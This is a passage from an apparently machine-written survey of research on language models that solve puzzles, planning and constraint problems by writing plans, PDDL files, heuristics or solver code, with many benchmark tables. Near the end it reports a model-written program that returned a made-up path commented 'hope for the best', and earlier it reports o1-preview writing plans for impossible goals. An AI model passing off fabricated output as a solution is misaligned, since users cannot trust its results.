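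Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They are right that writing a textbook function is little evidence that a model can devise an algorithm. But for someone who needs the puzzle solved, it doesn't matter whether the model remembered the program or invented it.

### The same puzzles with Python

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave the four puzzles to DeepSeek and Qwen 3 models, with and without long reasoning. The models answered directly, wrote code and simulated it themselves, or wrote code for Python to run. With a fourth method, a scratchpad, they could save notes and spread a long answer over up to five responses. These are DeepSeek-R1's successes in five attempts on two of the puzzles:

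| Puzzle | Method | Size 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Direct answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Simulated code | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Scratchpad | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Code run in Python | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| BlocksWorld | Direct answer | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BlocksWorld | Simulated code | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
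| BlocksWorld | Scratchpad | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BlocksWorld | Code run in Python | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four models solved every Tower of Hanoi instance with Python. On BlocksWorld, the versions without long reasoning did much worse than R1. DeepSeek-V3's programs succeeded in one of five attempts at every size, and Qwen 3's in two of five. The identical scores across sizes suggest that each attempt used one program for all six sizes, in which case each Python row is based on five programs instead of thirty.

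Tools didn't help on Checker Jumping, where every model failed at every size with every method. The programs probably implemented a rule incorrectly or returned their moves in a format the grading code rejected. Size can't be the reason, because three checkers of each color and a gap have only 140 arrangements, which a program can search in an instant.

The River Crossing scores are also questionable. With Python, R1 succeeded four times out of five at every size, up to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept the original boat sizes, which would make puzzles with seven or more pairs unsolvable, so either the description or the grading must be wrong. Their results for Tower of Hanoi and BlocksWorld don't have this problem.

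Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles that require rearranging items with a fixed set of operations. Breadth-first search solves each one in under a tenth of a second. The models scored 17% to 42% in text and 76% to 94% with tools. Accuracy in text fell below half once the shortest solution reached 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model. GPT-4o, for example, solved 78% of 10-step puzzles and 34% of 30-step puzzles. Guo and colleagues fit this decline with an error rate that starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step.

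They attribute the limit to the architecture, partly because training a model on solutions of optimal length gained only 0.9 points. But the failure of one training method doesn't show that others would fail too. The limit also doesn't apply to every puzzle. R1 wrote flawless solutions to the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, each at least 127 moves long. Tower of Hanoi has a well-known procedure that a model can follow, while these puzzles require it to search.

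### The 8-puzzle without code

The 8-puzzle has no such simple procedure. Its board is always 3 × 3, but the shortest solution can take from 0 to 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 random boards, spread evenly over five ranges of solution length, without letting them run code.

They compared three prompts. One contained only the rules, another added three solved boards with the position after every move, and a third used the same boards to demonstrate a search guided by how far each tile is from its place. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of boards with the first prompt, 22% with the second and 30% with the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one board with the first prompt and none with the others, while Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Success didn't fall steadily as solutions got longer, but with only ten boards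 in each range, chance could easily hide a trend.

After a failure, the model had up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid position. There were three levels of feedback:

- *Repeat* presented this position as a new puzzle, with no comment.
- *Specific* also described the failure, for example by naming the tile that the model had moved illegally.
- *Suggestive* added the length of the shortest solution from there.

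GPT-5-Thinking's total rose from 30% to 68% with the search prompt and suggestive feedback. Its successful runs averaged 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 18% with plain repetition, so a large part of its gain came from keeping its progress and trying again. With the solved boards, GPT-5-Thinking scored lower when the feedback was more detailed.

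In a final test, a program listed the legal moves and the model only had to choose one. The program made the move and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved any of the boards. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the run. GPT-5-mini usually used all 50 moves, but its tiles ended up only about six squares closer to their places in total.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. But the test also made planning harder, because each request showed the model only the current board and its last move, not the positions it had already visited or any plan it had made. Repeatedly rotating three tiles around a corner of the board brings back the starting position after 12 moves without reversing any move, and a model that sees only its last move can't detect this. The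 result is therefore weak evidence about how well a model could plan with a record of its earlier steps. A program can easily keep such a record, and breadth-first search can cover all 181,440 solvable boards within seconds.

### A hundred blocks

On small planning problems, formalizing isn't always better than answering directly. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), GPT-4o solved 60 of 100 BlocksWorld problems by formalizing them and 33 by answering directly, but the reasoning model o3-mini didn't benefit from formalizing.

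In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, a revised version of *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested far more blocks, using 200 problems with 5 to 100 blocks. A hundred blocks have about 10^165 possible arrangements, but describing the starting arrangement takes at most 201 facts: one for what each block rests on, up to one for each block with nothing on top, and one for the empty hand.

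With direct answers, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had all fallen to 20% or less by 30 blocks. When formalizing, the models received the PDDL domain and wrote only the problem file. Gemini stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen, which is not a reasoning model, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100. Its problem files often contained extra facts about the starting state or lacked part of the goal.

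The two sets of scores don't measure quite the same thing. The planner ran out of time on larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared each file with a reference and counted an exact match as a correct plan. Gemini's 100% therefore means it translated every problem correctly, but a user would still need a planner that can handle 100 blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but finding some plan is easy, because putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks takes at most four actions per block.

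Splitting up the translation solved Qwen's problem. In this *divide-and-conquer* method, the model first writes the top of the file, with the names of the blocks. It then receives the description one sentence at a time and writes one line of PDDL for each. This raised Qwen's accuracy at 100 blocks from 30% to 100%, but required a separate model call for every sentence. Kadıoğlu and colleagues found no such benefit when they split a constraint model over several calls, though the sections of their model refer to one another, whereas each line of PDDL here is independent of the others.

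### Programs that write the formalization

Sentences such as "block 1 is on top of block 3" are already close to PDDL. People usually describe large collections more briefly, for example by saying that all the even-numbered blocks are in one stack. Jiang and colleagues call a problem *unraveling* if a short description like this stands for a very long list of facts. They wrote 270 such problems in BlocksWorld and three other domains involving elevators, deliveries and serving sandwiches to children.

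For these problems, they had the model write a Python program that prints the PDDL file. Suppose that 1,000 blocks include one stack of all the even-numbered blocks, in order with block 2 at the bottom, and that the odd-numbered blocks lie separately on the table. This program prints the starting facts:

```python
n = 1000
print("(arm-empty)")
print("(on-table b2)")
for i in range(4, n + 1, 2):
    print(f"(on b{i} b{i - 2})")
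print(f"(clear b{n})")
for i in range(1, n + 1, 2):
    print(f"(on-table b{i})")
    print(f"(clear b{i})")
```

These nine lines print 1,502 facts, and they can describe 10,000 blocks if only the first line is changed. The model itself doesn't search for a plan or even write out the problem.

Direct answers almost never succeeded on the unraveling problems. Writing the PDDL by hand worked better but often became less accurate as the problems grew. In the sandwich domain, Gemini 3 Flash still got 80% right with 300 children and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 90%, but neither could complete the files for 1,000. When the models wrote programs to generate the PDDL, the best models were accurate at every size in the main test. DeepSeek's reasoning also stayed about the same length, whereas writing the file by hand took up to almost four times as many reasoning tokens on large problems.

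Weaker models still made mistakes in the loops. In one sandwich problem, children 2 to 11 wait at table 1, children 12 to 21 at table 2, and child 1 and everyone from 22 on at table 3. Qwen's program divided the children into consecutive groups starting with child 1, so it put some of them at the wrong table. The resulting file is well formed, so the mistake would not trigger an error. When the prompt included an instruction to review repeating patterns before finishing the program, Qwen's accuracy rose in all four domains.

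## One program for a whole planning domain

In classical planning, a single agent knows the complete state of the world and every action has one fixed effect. Researchers have been improving planners for such problems for decades, so a model's plans and programs compete with strong existing tools. The rules are usually already written in PDDL, with one domain file for the problem type and one problem file for each instance. A company that dispatches trucks every morning has many instances of the same domain, and it can ask a model for each plan or for one program that produces all of them.

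### Direct plans against planners

PlanBench, a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, has 600 BlocksWorld instances with three to five blocks. It also has a disguised version, Mystery BlocksWorld, which renames the actions and facts. Renaming doesn't affect a planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels, but a model that relies on training text about stacking blocks should do worse.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, report these percentages of solved instances for prompts without a worked example:

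| | BlocksWorld | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 0.8 |
| o1-preview | 98 | 53 |
| Fast Downward (a planner) | 100 | 100 |

o1-preview was far ahead of the earlier models, but its score fell to 37% when the names were random strings. On 110 larger instances, whose shortest plans take 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 24% even with the ordinary names. It also had trouble with impossible goals. Out of 100 such instances it recognized 27, and for 54 it wrote out a full plan anyway. Fast Downward needed an average of 0.12 seconds per BlocksWorld instance, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview.

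A year later, the best models had caught up with a standard planner on much harder instances. For *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new instances in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest BlocksWorld instance has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, a list of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains, and had one attempt without tools. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The planner LAMA had half an hour per instance on one processor core. A 2026 revision by Corrêa and colleagues added Gemini 3.1 Pro and a newer planner, Scorpion Maidu.

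| Solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | Unchanged |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | Unchanged |

GPT-5's tie with LAMA depends on two domains. GPT-5 solved 83 of the 90 instances in Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) and Spanner (collecting tools along a corridor), while LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 instances and GPT-5 solved 122. LAMA's largest lead is in Rovers, where several vehicles on another planet collect samples and send back data.

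When the names were disguised, R1 solved 41% fewer instances, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Familiar words therefore explain little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Several of the other models' plans had more than 500 actions, so the need for a long plan no longer rules out asking a model for the plan directly.

### What to ask for instead of a plan

With the rules in PDDL, a model can write several things other than the plan itself. They differ in how often the user needs the model, and in what the user can rely on:

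| The model writes | How often | Is every returned plan valid? | Is a plan found whenever one exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Per instance | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| A function that builds plans without searching | Per domain | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| A heuristic for a search | Per domain | Yes | Yes, given enough time and memory, if the search never discards a state because of its estimate |
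| A function that picks the next action from a list of legal ones | Per domain | Yes | No guarantee |
| A problem file for a planner | Per instance | Yes, if the file is right | Yes, if the file is right and a complete planner has enough time and memory |
| Both PDDL files | Domain file once, problem file per instance | Yes, if both files are right | As above, if both files are right |

For entries marked "no guarantee" in the table, a validator such as VAL can still check each plan before anyone uses it. The validator checks plans only against the PDDL, so it can't catch a plan that breaks a rule missing from the domain file.

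### A function that doesn't search

The goal of *generalized planning* is to find one procedure that solves every instance of a domain. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such procedures in three stages. GPT-4 first summarized the domain in words. The next prompt asked for a simple strategy that works "without using search", a phrase they included because GPT-4 often proposed a search without it in early trials. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the strategy as a Python function.

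In their Delivery domain, a robot takes newspapers from a home base to several addresses. A function for it could look like this:

```python
def get_plan(objects, init, goal):
    home = next(f[1] for f in init if f[0] == "isHomeBase")
    papers = [f[1] for f in init if f[0] == "unpacked"]
    stops = [f[1] for f in goal if f[0] == "satisfied"]
    plan = [f"(pick-up {p} {home})" for p, s in zip(papers, stops)]
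    here = home
    for p, s in zip(papers, stops):
        plan += [f"(move {here} {s})", f"(deliver {p} {s})"]
        here = s
    return plan
```

For 100 addresses, this function returns 300 actions without searching through alternatives. But the plan works only if the robot starts at the home base and there are enough newspapers. If either condition fails, the function still returns a plan, and only a validator will reveal the mistake.

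The researchers ran each function on small training instances and returned any failure to GPT-4, up to four times. The message could contain a Python error, a timeout, a badly formatted action or VAL's explanation of why the plan was invalid. The final function then had to solve 30 larger instances. Silver and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times per domain, which gave these average percentages:

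| Domain | Full method | No summary or strategy | No debugging | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 100 | 100 | 62 | 11 |
| Delivery | 90 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Gripper | 90 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Ferry | 80 | 20 | 26 | 0 |
| Heavy | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Spanner | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miconic | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 62 | 55 | 24 | 4 |

Debugging made by far the largest difference of any stage, although it also gave GPT-4 up to four more attempts. Writing a summary and strategy first helped a lot in Ferry but hurt performance in Heavy, where the task is to stack items in order of weight. This agrees with the mixed results for self-written plans in general programming. A bad strategy is hard to fix at the coding stage because every correction to the code still starts from that strategy.

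### Correcting the strategy first

Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs Through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, therefore look for mistakes in the strategy before asking for any Python:

1. The model describes the domain in ordinary language and writes a strategy in pseudocode, which has loops and conditions but can't run.
2. It follows the pseudocode to write plans for six small instances.
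3. VAL checks the plans. If one is wrong, the model explains which part of the pseudocode caused the mistake and revises it, for up to five rounds.
4. The model writes up to three programs from the best pseudocode and revises each up to six times. The system keeps the program that solves the most of the six instances.

In a domain with trucks and airplanes, one strategy was to drive a package to the airport and load it straight onto the plane. VAL rejected the resulting plan because the package was still in the truck. The model then added a step to unload it. The method can also misidentify the source of an error, since the model may make a mistake while following a correct strategy.

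These are the percentages of instances that DeepSeek-V3.2's programs solved, averaged over three runs. The earlier method is the one by Silver and colleagues, with the same model:

| Domain | Earlier method | Corrected strategy |
|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 67 | 100 |
| Delivery | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 100 | 100 |
| Gripper | 67 | 100 |
| Grippers | 91 | 100 |
| Heavy | 67 | 100 |
| Spanner | 33 | 100 |
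| Logistics | 0 | 88 |
| Hiking | 33 | 86 |
| Goldminer | 66 | 85 |
| Miconic | 41 | 83 |
| Visitall | 83 | 82 |
| Transport | 100 | 67 |
| Minigrid | 77 | 64 |
| Rovers | 16 | 60 |
| Satellite | 15 | 45 |
| Beluga | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 56 | 82 |

Part of the 26-point gain comes from other changes. When Stein and colleagues rebuilt the earlier method with prompts like their own and chose the program by its test results, it averaged 68%. The remaining 14 points come from three additions, which they removed one at a time with other models:

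| Model | Full method | Only one initial program | Strategy not corrected | No explanation before code revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 40 | 49 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 45 | 50 | 42 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 64 | 65 | 59 | 54 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that all three additions are needed, but the averages fully support this only for GPT-4o. Correcting the strategy made Llama slightly worse, and extra initial programs made no difference for Qwen. Having the model explain a code error before fixing it was the only addition that helped all three models. Each domain had three runs, and programs often solve everything or nothing, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

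Stein and colleagues read the programs that had solved every test instance, which covered 14 domains for DeepSeek, and found that they work for instances of any size that the standard generators can produce. On instances that both solved, these programs were faster than a search with the standard FF heuristic 97% of the time, and their plans were 1.1 times as long on average. But the FF search was more reliable across domains, solving 95% of the instances within the same 45-second limit as the programs. It did badly only in Spanner, where it solved 15%.

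The researchers also gave seven domains new but sensible names. In one, a ferry carrying cars became a squirrel carrying nuts between trees. GPT-4o averaged 76% with both the old and the new names, which suggests that it wasn't simply repeating solutions from its training data. Its average fell to 35% when they replaced the names with labels like "action 1".

### A heuristic for the planner

Some domains have no simple strategy. In Sokoban, for example, a careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall, so a program usually has to search. A PDDL domain already supplies the successor function that Katz and colleagues had GPT-4 write, but searching a large instance also requires a good heuristic.

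In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write heuristics in Python. The prompt contained the domain, two training instances, heuristics for two other domains and parts of the planner's code. A model wrote 25 heuristics per domain. Each heuristic then guided a search on 99 training instances, with a limit of five minutes per instance, and the heuristic that solved the most instances was used in the test.

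The planner used *greedy best-first search*, which always extends the state with the lowest heuristic estimate and ignores the number of actions already taken. This often finds a plan quickly but gives no guarantee about its length, so the heuristic doesn't have to be admissible and may overestimate. R1's heuristic for BlocksWorld adds two actions for every misplaced block and two more for each block above it. If one misplaced block sits on another, the estimate is 2 + 4 = 6, although four actions can be enough.

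R1's heuristic for Spanner shows how domain knowledge can help. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, where tightening each loose nut uses up one spanner. Walking past a needed spanner makes the instance unsolvable. The heuristic assigns a reachable spanner to every nut and adds a million to its estimate if none is left, so the search avoids states with too few spanners. The search solved 70 of 90 instances with this heuristic and no more than 30 with any of the standard ones.

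The test instances were much larger than the training ones, with up to 488 blocks compared with 29:

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF | Python | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek V3 | Python | 283 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Python | 296 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Additive, the best of six standard heuristics | C++ | 324 |
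| Learned from solved instances by an earlier method | C++ | 371 |

R1's heuristics won even though the Python planner is much slower than the C++ one. But in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern without stepping on wet tiles, R1's heuristic solved four instances, compared with ten for FF in the same planner.

About 8.5% of R1's heuristics crashed on every training instance, as did 64.5% of those from a distilled model with 14 billion parameters. Most of these failures are harmless because the final heuristic is chosen from 25 candidates. If a bad heuristic is chosen, it can slow the search but can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner generates every state from the PDDL rules.

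Earlier the same year, *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) had used model-written heuristics for problems with numerical quantities. The rules and the heuristic are both written in Rust, a programming language that can express some problems that are hard to write in PDDL. In many cases the method matched the best planners for numerical problems.

### One legal action at a time

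A generated function can also choose actions without planning ahead. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), the planner calls the function with the current state and the list of legal actions. The function returns one action, the planner carries it out, and the two steps repeat until the state meets the goal. If the function crashes or returns an illegal action, the planner takes a random legal one.

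Every returned plan is provably valid, because each action was legal when the planner carried it out and the planner returns a plan only after reaching the goal. However, nothing prevents the function from going around in circles, so it may never return a plan.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a search with a generated heuristic finds a plan whenever one exists, if the number of states is finite and the search has enough time and memory. To guarantee this, they replace infinite estimates with a large number. R1's Spanner heuristic, for instance, returns infinity for every state unless the worker has the name used in the examples, "bob". A search that discards states with infinite estimates would then wrongly report that no plan exists.

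The tests of the action-choosing functions covered ten domains with 90 instances each. The best functions came from three models and solved 563 of the 900 instances, compared with 557 for the LAMA planner. They solved every instance in six domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban. Results on small training instances showed which domains needed a search, and using a search in those domains raised the total to 630.

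Eight of these domains also appear in the tests of direct plans and heuristics, with instances from similar distributions. LAMA's scores on the two sets are within about ten percentage points of each other in every domain, so a rough comparison is possible:

| Domain | GPT-5's direct plans | R1's heuristics | Choosing actions | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 47% | 73% | 100% | 68% |
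| Childsnack | 84% | 24% | 12% | 39% |
| Floortile | 22% | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| Miconic | 78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rovers | 31% | 36% | 13% | 74% |
| Sokoban | 33% | 33% | 0% | 44% |
| Spanner | 100% | 78% | 100% | 33% |
| Transport | 60% | 66% | 100% | 73% |
| All eight | 57% | 52% | 53% | 56% |

The totals are almost equal, but the results for single domains differ greatly. Someone with one domain to solve therefore learns little from the totals and should try several methods on a few small instances. The totals also come from different models. Only DeepSeek R1 has results for both of the first two methods. It solved 44% with direct plans and 52% with heuristics, for which it had 25 attempts per domain.

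The action-choosing functions can produce very poor plans. In Transport, some of their plans cost about 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because the code sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones. The generated heuristics led to plans about as good as a planner's. Replacing all names with symbols had no consistent effect, and in three domains the action-choosing functions still solved every instance.

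### When the model writes the PDDL

All of these programs need a domain file, so a user who has only a description in words first has to translate the problem into PDDL. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a person wrote the domain file and one example problem file, and GPT-4 translated each new instance into a problem file for Fast Downward.

Without the example, GPT-4 solved none of the instances in any of seven domains. One of its files contained an invented fact, `(empty)`, and left out that the bottom block was on the table. With the example, the method solved 85% to 100% of the 20 instances in each of five domains, 20% in Termes and none in Floortile, counting plans that weren't the shortest. The average was 69%, compared with 17% when GPT-4 wrote the plans itself after seeing an example.

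*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the domain file too. The model is given a description that names the actions but omits their preconditions and effects. It chooses when to edit the files, check their syntax, run a planner or request comments on the plan. The comments come from a separate model call that is given the description and the plan but not the PDDL. They can identify errors such as moving a ring while another ring lies on top of it.

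Laule and colleagues tested this and other methods once on each of 106 problems from four domains, using DeepSeek v4 Flash:

| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Wrong plan | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without comments on the plan | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder with a fixed order of steps | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |
| NL2Plan (an earlier staged method) | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
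| VML_PDDL (chooses among several drafts) | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Chain of thought, no PDDL | – | – | 27 | 79 |

Direct answers did better than both earlier methods for writing PDDL and better than PDDLCoder without its comments. Using a planner was therefore an advantage only when something checked the meaning of the PDDL files as well as their syntax. The comments removed about two thirds of the wrong plans, which a planner can't detect because each one is valid under the rules the model wrote. However, chain of thought solved no problems with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest.

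Weaker models often failed much earlier. Llama 4 Scout produced invalid PDDL for 99 of the 106 problems and solved none. Gemma 4 31B wrote valid PDDL for 98 problems but solved only 65, mostly because it failed to detect faults in its plans.

### How the costs spread

R1's 25 heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain. Its direct plans cost $9.13 in total, or about 1.3 cents each if that total covers both versions of all 360 instances. At that rate, the heuristics are cheaper for a domain with more than about 60 instances. GPT-5's plans cost about 14 cents each on the same assumption, so six of them cost more than R1's heuristics for a whole domain.

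These figures leave out the computer time for the searches. Testing 25 heuristics on 99 instances, with five minutes for each, takes up to 206 processor-hours per domain, and every new instance needs its own search. A function that builds the plan directly can solve new instances without a search. Stein and colleagues paid about $5.50 for programs in all 17 domains, or 32 cents per domain, though generating them took from 11 minutes to five and a half hours each.

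PDDLCoder used about 206,000 tokens per problem, roughly 21 times as many as chain of thought, and wrote a new domain file and problem file each time. A company with many instances could generate the domain file once, check it carefully, and then generate only a short problem file for each new instance.

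## Which kind of program to ask for, and whether to ask for speed

A program can contain its own search or leave the searching to a solver, and the prompt can ask for correct results alone or for speed as well. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested every combination of these choices with three types of program:

- In *plain Python*, the model writes the whole search and may use only the standard library.
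- In *Python with OR-Tools*, the model states the variables, constraints and objective in Python. CP-SAT, the constraint solver in Google's OR-Tools library, does the searching.
- In *MiniZinc with OR-Tools*, the model states the problem in MiniZinc, and CP-SAT again does the searching. The model also writes a Python function that puts the solver's values into the required format.

For each of 100 problem types, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote one program of every kind with a baseline prompt, then another with an efficiency prompt. For the two kinds of Python program, the baseline prompt asked only for a correct solver. The efficiency prompt asked for heuristics, pruning and tight bounds on the objective, and told the model not to rely mainly on simple exhaustive search.

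The benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, includes bus driver scheduling, square packing and nonograms. Any valid solution counts as correct in 58 of its 100 problem types, while the other 42 require an optimal one. The results cover only 2,565 of the 4,577 instances because Wang and colleagues dropped every instance that their reference solver couldn't settle within 256 seconds.

### The checks and the rules

Each new program had to pass two checks. The *smoke check* ran it on a small instance and tested whether the output had the right format and plausible values. The *scaling check* ran it on a harder instance with a 30-second limit. After a failure, the model got the program back with an error message and could revise it, up to four times in total.

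Neither check tested whether the solution was right, so silent failures could pass both, as they did with MSMT on SearchBench. Wang and colleagues graded the solutions only afterwards, when they ran the finished programs on all instances, allowing 256 seconds for each.

The prompts also had to keep the models to the assigned type of program. When asked to use OR-Tools, models tended to add a hand-written Python search that took over on hard instances, so Wang and colleagues banned such fallbacks and all other solvers. They also banned time limits inside the code, because models often added them, which would have cut some searches short.

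### Most correct answers, or fewest wrong ones

Each cell of the table gives three percentages. *Correct* is the share of all instances for which the program returned a right solution, and *provided* is the share for which it returned any well-formed solution. *Fidelity* is correct divided by provided, so it measures how often a returned solution is right.

| Program type | Prompt | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
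|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | Baseline | 63.4 / 78.1 / 81.2 | 60.6 / 70.8 / 85.6 | 29.1 / 47.8 / 60.9 |
| Plain Python | Efficiency | 63.0 / 78.1 / 80.7 | 64.0 / 76.1 / 84.1 | 29.5 / 56.8 / 51.9 |
| Python with OR-Tools | Baseline | 70.2 / 78.6 / 89.3 | 71.6 / 81.6 / 87.8 | 43.9 / 52.3 / 83.9 |
| Python with OR-Tools | Efficiency | 71.1 / 80.2 / 88.7 | 72.2 / 81.4 / 88.7 | 36.5 / 53.8 / 67.8 |
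| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | Baseline | 52.2 / 56.5 / 92.4 | 54.4 / 58.8 / 92.5 | 30.0 / 33.8 / 88.8 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | Efficiency | 54.1 / 59.7 / 90.6 | 50.8 / 57.0 / 89.1 | 26.9 / 32.3 / 83.3 |

Every model solved the most instances using Python with OR-Tools. On calendar and trip problems, by contrast, models had mostly done better with plain Python than with the Z3 solver. MiniZinc had the highest fidelity but solved far fewer instances. Out of 1,000 instances, GPT-5.3-Codex's baseline programs would return 786 solutions with OR-Tools (84 wrong), 781 with plain Python (147 wrong), and 565 with MiniZinc (43 wrong).

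A plain Python program returns whatever its search produces, so a mistake in the search can lead to a wrong answer. A solution from CP-SAT at least satisfies every constraint the language model wrote. MiniZinc also checks the types and structure of the problem description before the solver starts, so some faulty descriptions produce an error instead of a wrong answer.

MiniZinc's higher fidelity may come partly from answering easier instances. Most of the missing answers were timeouts, and a program type that times out on hard instances has fewer chances to get them wrong. Comparing fidelity only on instances that all three types answered would remove this effect. The paper's figures also conflict. Its appendix gives an error rate of 12.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex's baseline MiniZinc solutions, which would be worse than with OR-Tools in Python, but the main results imply 7.6%.

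Wang and colleagues attribute MiniZinc's low number of correct answers to the models' weaker command of the language, since both types of program use the same solver. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate that cause from two others. The MiniZinc programs also needed the extra formatting function, and MiniZinc has to convert each description into a form that CP-SAT can read.

### Where the wrong answers came from

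Wang and colleagues examined the OR-Tools programs written in Python with the baseline prompt. They read the code for 12 problem types, which accounted for 750 of the 837 solutions that contradicted the reference description, and found four causes:

- In 38% of the cases, the model had left out part of a long description.
- In 36%, it had used a different output convention from the verifier. In a kidney exchange problem, all three models showed an unmatched patient as matched with themselves, which the verifier rejected.
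- In 16%, it had solved a more familiar problem. In one, a buyer has to collect goods and may skip cities, but two models required a tour of every city.
- In 10%, it had misread a special value. In one puzzle, a fuel cost of 0 meant a free move, but GPT-5.3-Codex treated it as a missing connection.

The conventions are mismatched partly because the benchmark's descriptions often don't specify which one to use. A user who describes the output exactly should therefore see fewer silent failures than these figures suggest.

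Plain Python programs made the same mistakes and also had faulty searches. When GPT-5.3-Codex's program for packing squares ran out of search steps, it returned a list that put every square in the same corner. DeepSeek's program for a chess puzzle ended with a made-up path and the comment "hope for the best". Wang and colleagues estimate that search errors like these caused 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 51% of DeepSeek's and 29% of Gemini's.

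Misstated problems are also the main source of failure in more realistic work. *OR-License* (2026) tested 11 models on complete optimization projects for clients, and coding and delivery errors were the largest category for only two. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites an extreme case in which DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver a feasible problem 91.1% of the time but the right problem only 0.5%.

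The survey also describes a test called ReLoop that needs no reference solution. It changes a number in a constraint, such as a truck's capacity, and solves the problem again. If the best objective value stays the same, the program may have left out that constraint, or the constraint may not affect the optimum. Using the test raised a Claude Opus model's share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1%.

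The model can also write a checker. *CP-SynC* (2026) generates several MiniZinc descriptions and tests their solutions with model-written checkers. It also introduced the smaller benchmark that Wang and colleagues extended. DeepSeek-V3 reached 77.7% accuracy with *CP-SynC*, up from 56.7% with an earlier method. The gain combines the effects of the checkers and the extra attempts.

### What asking for speed did

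The efficiency prompt barely made programs faster. The paper's abstract gives median speed-ups of 1.03 to 1.12 times, and a speed-up of 1.12 times shortens a one-minute run to only about 54 seconds. According to the main text, the median speed-up for both Python types was about 1.0 for every model, and 40% to 63% of the instances solved with both prompts took longer with the efficiency prompt.

It also had little effect on correctness for the two stronger models, whose scores moved by less than four points. It mostly hurt DeepSeek, whose OR-Tools programs in Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5% correct. DeepSeek's plain Python programs returned solutions for nine percentage points more of the instances, but the share solved correctly rose by only 0.4 points, so nearly all the additional solutions were wrong.

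Wang and colleagues call this the *heuristic trap* and trace it to several patterns in the code.

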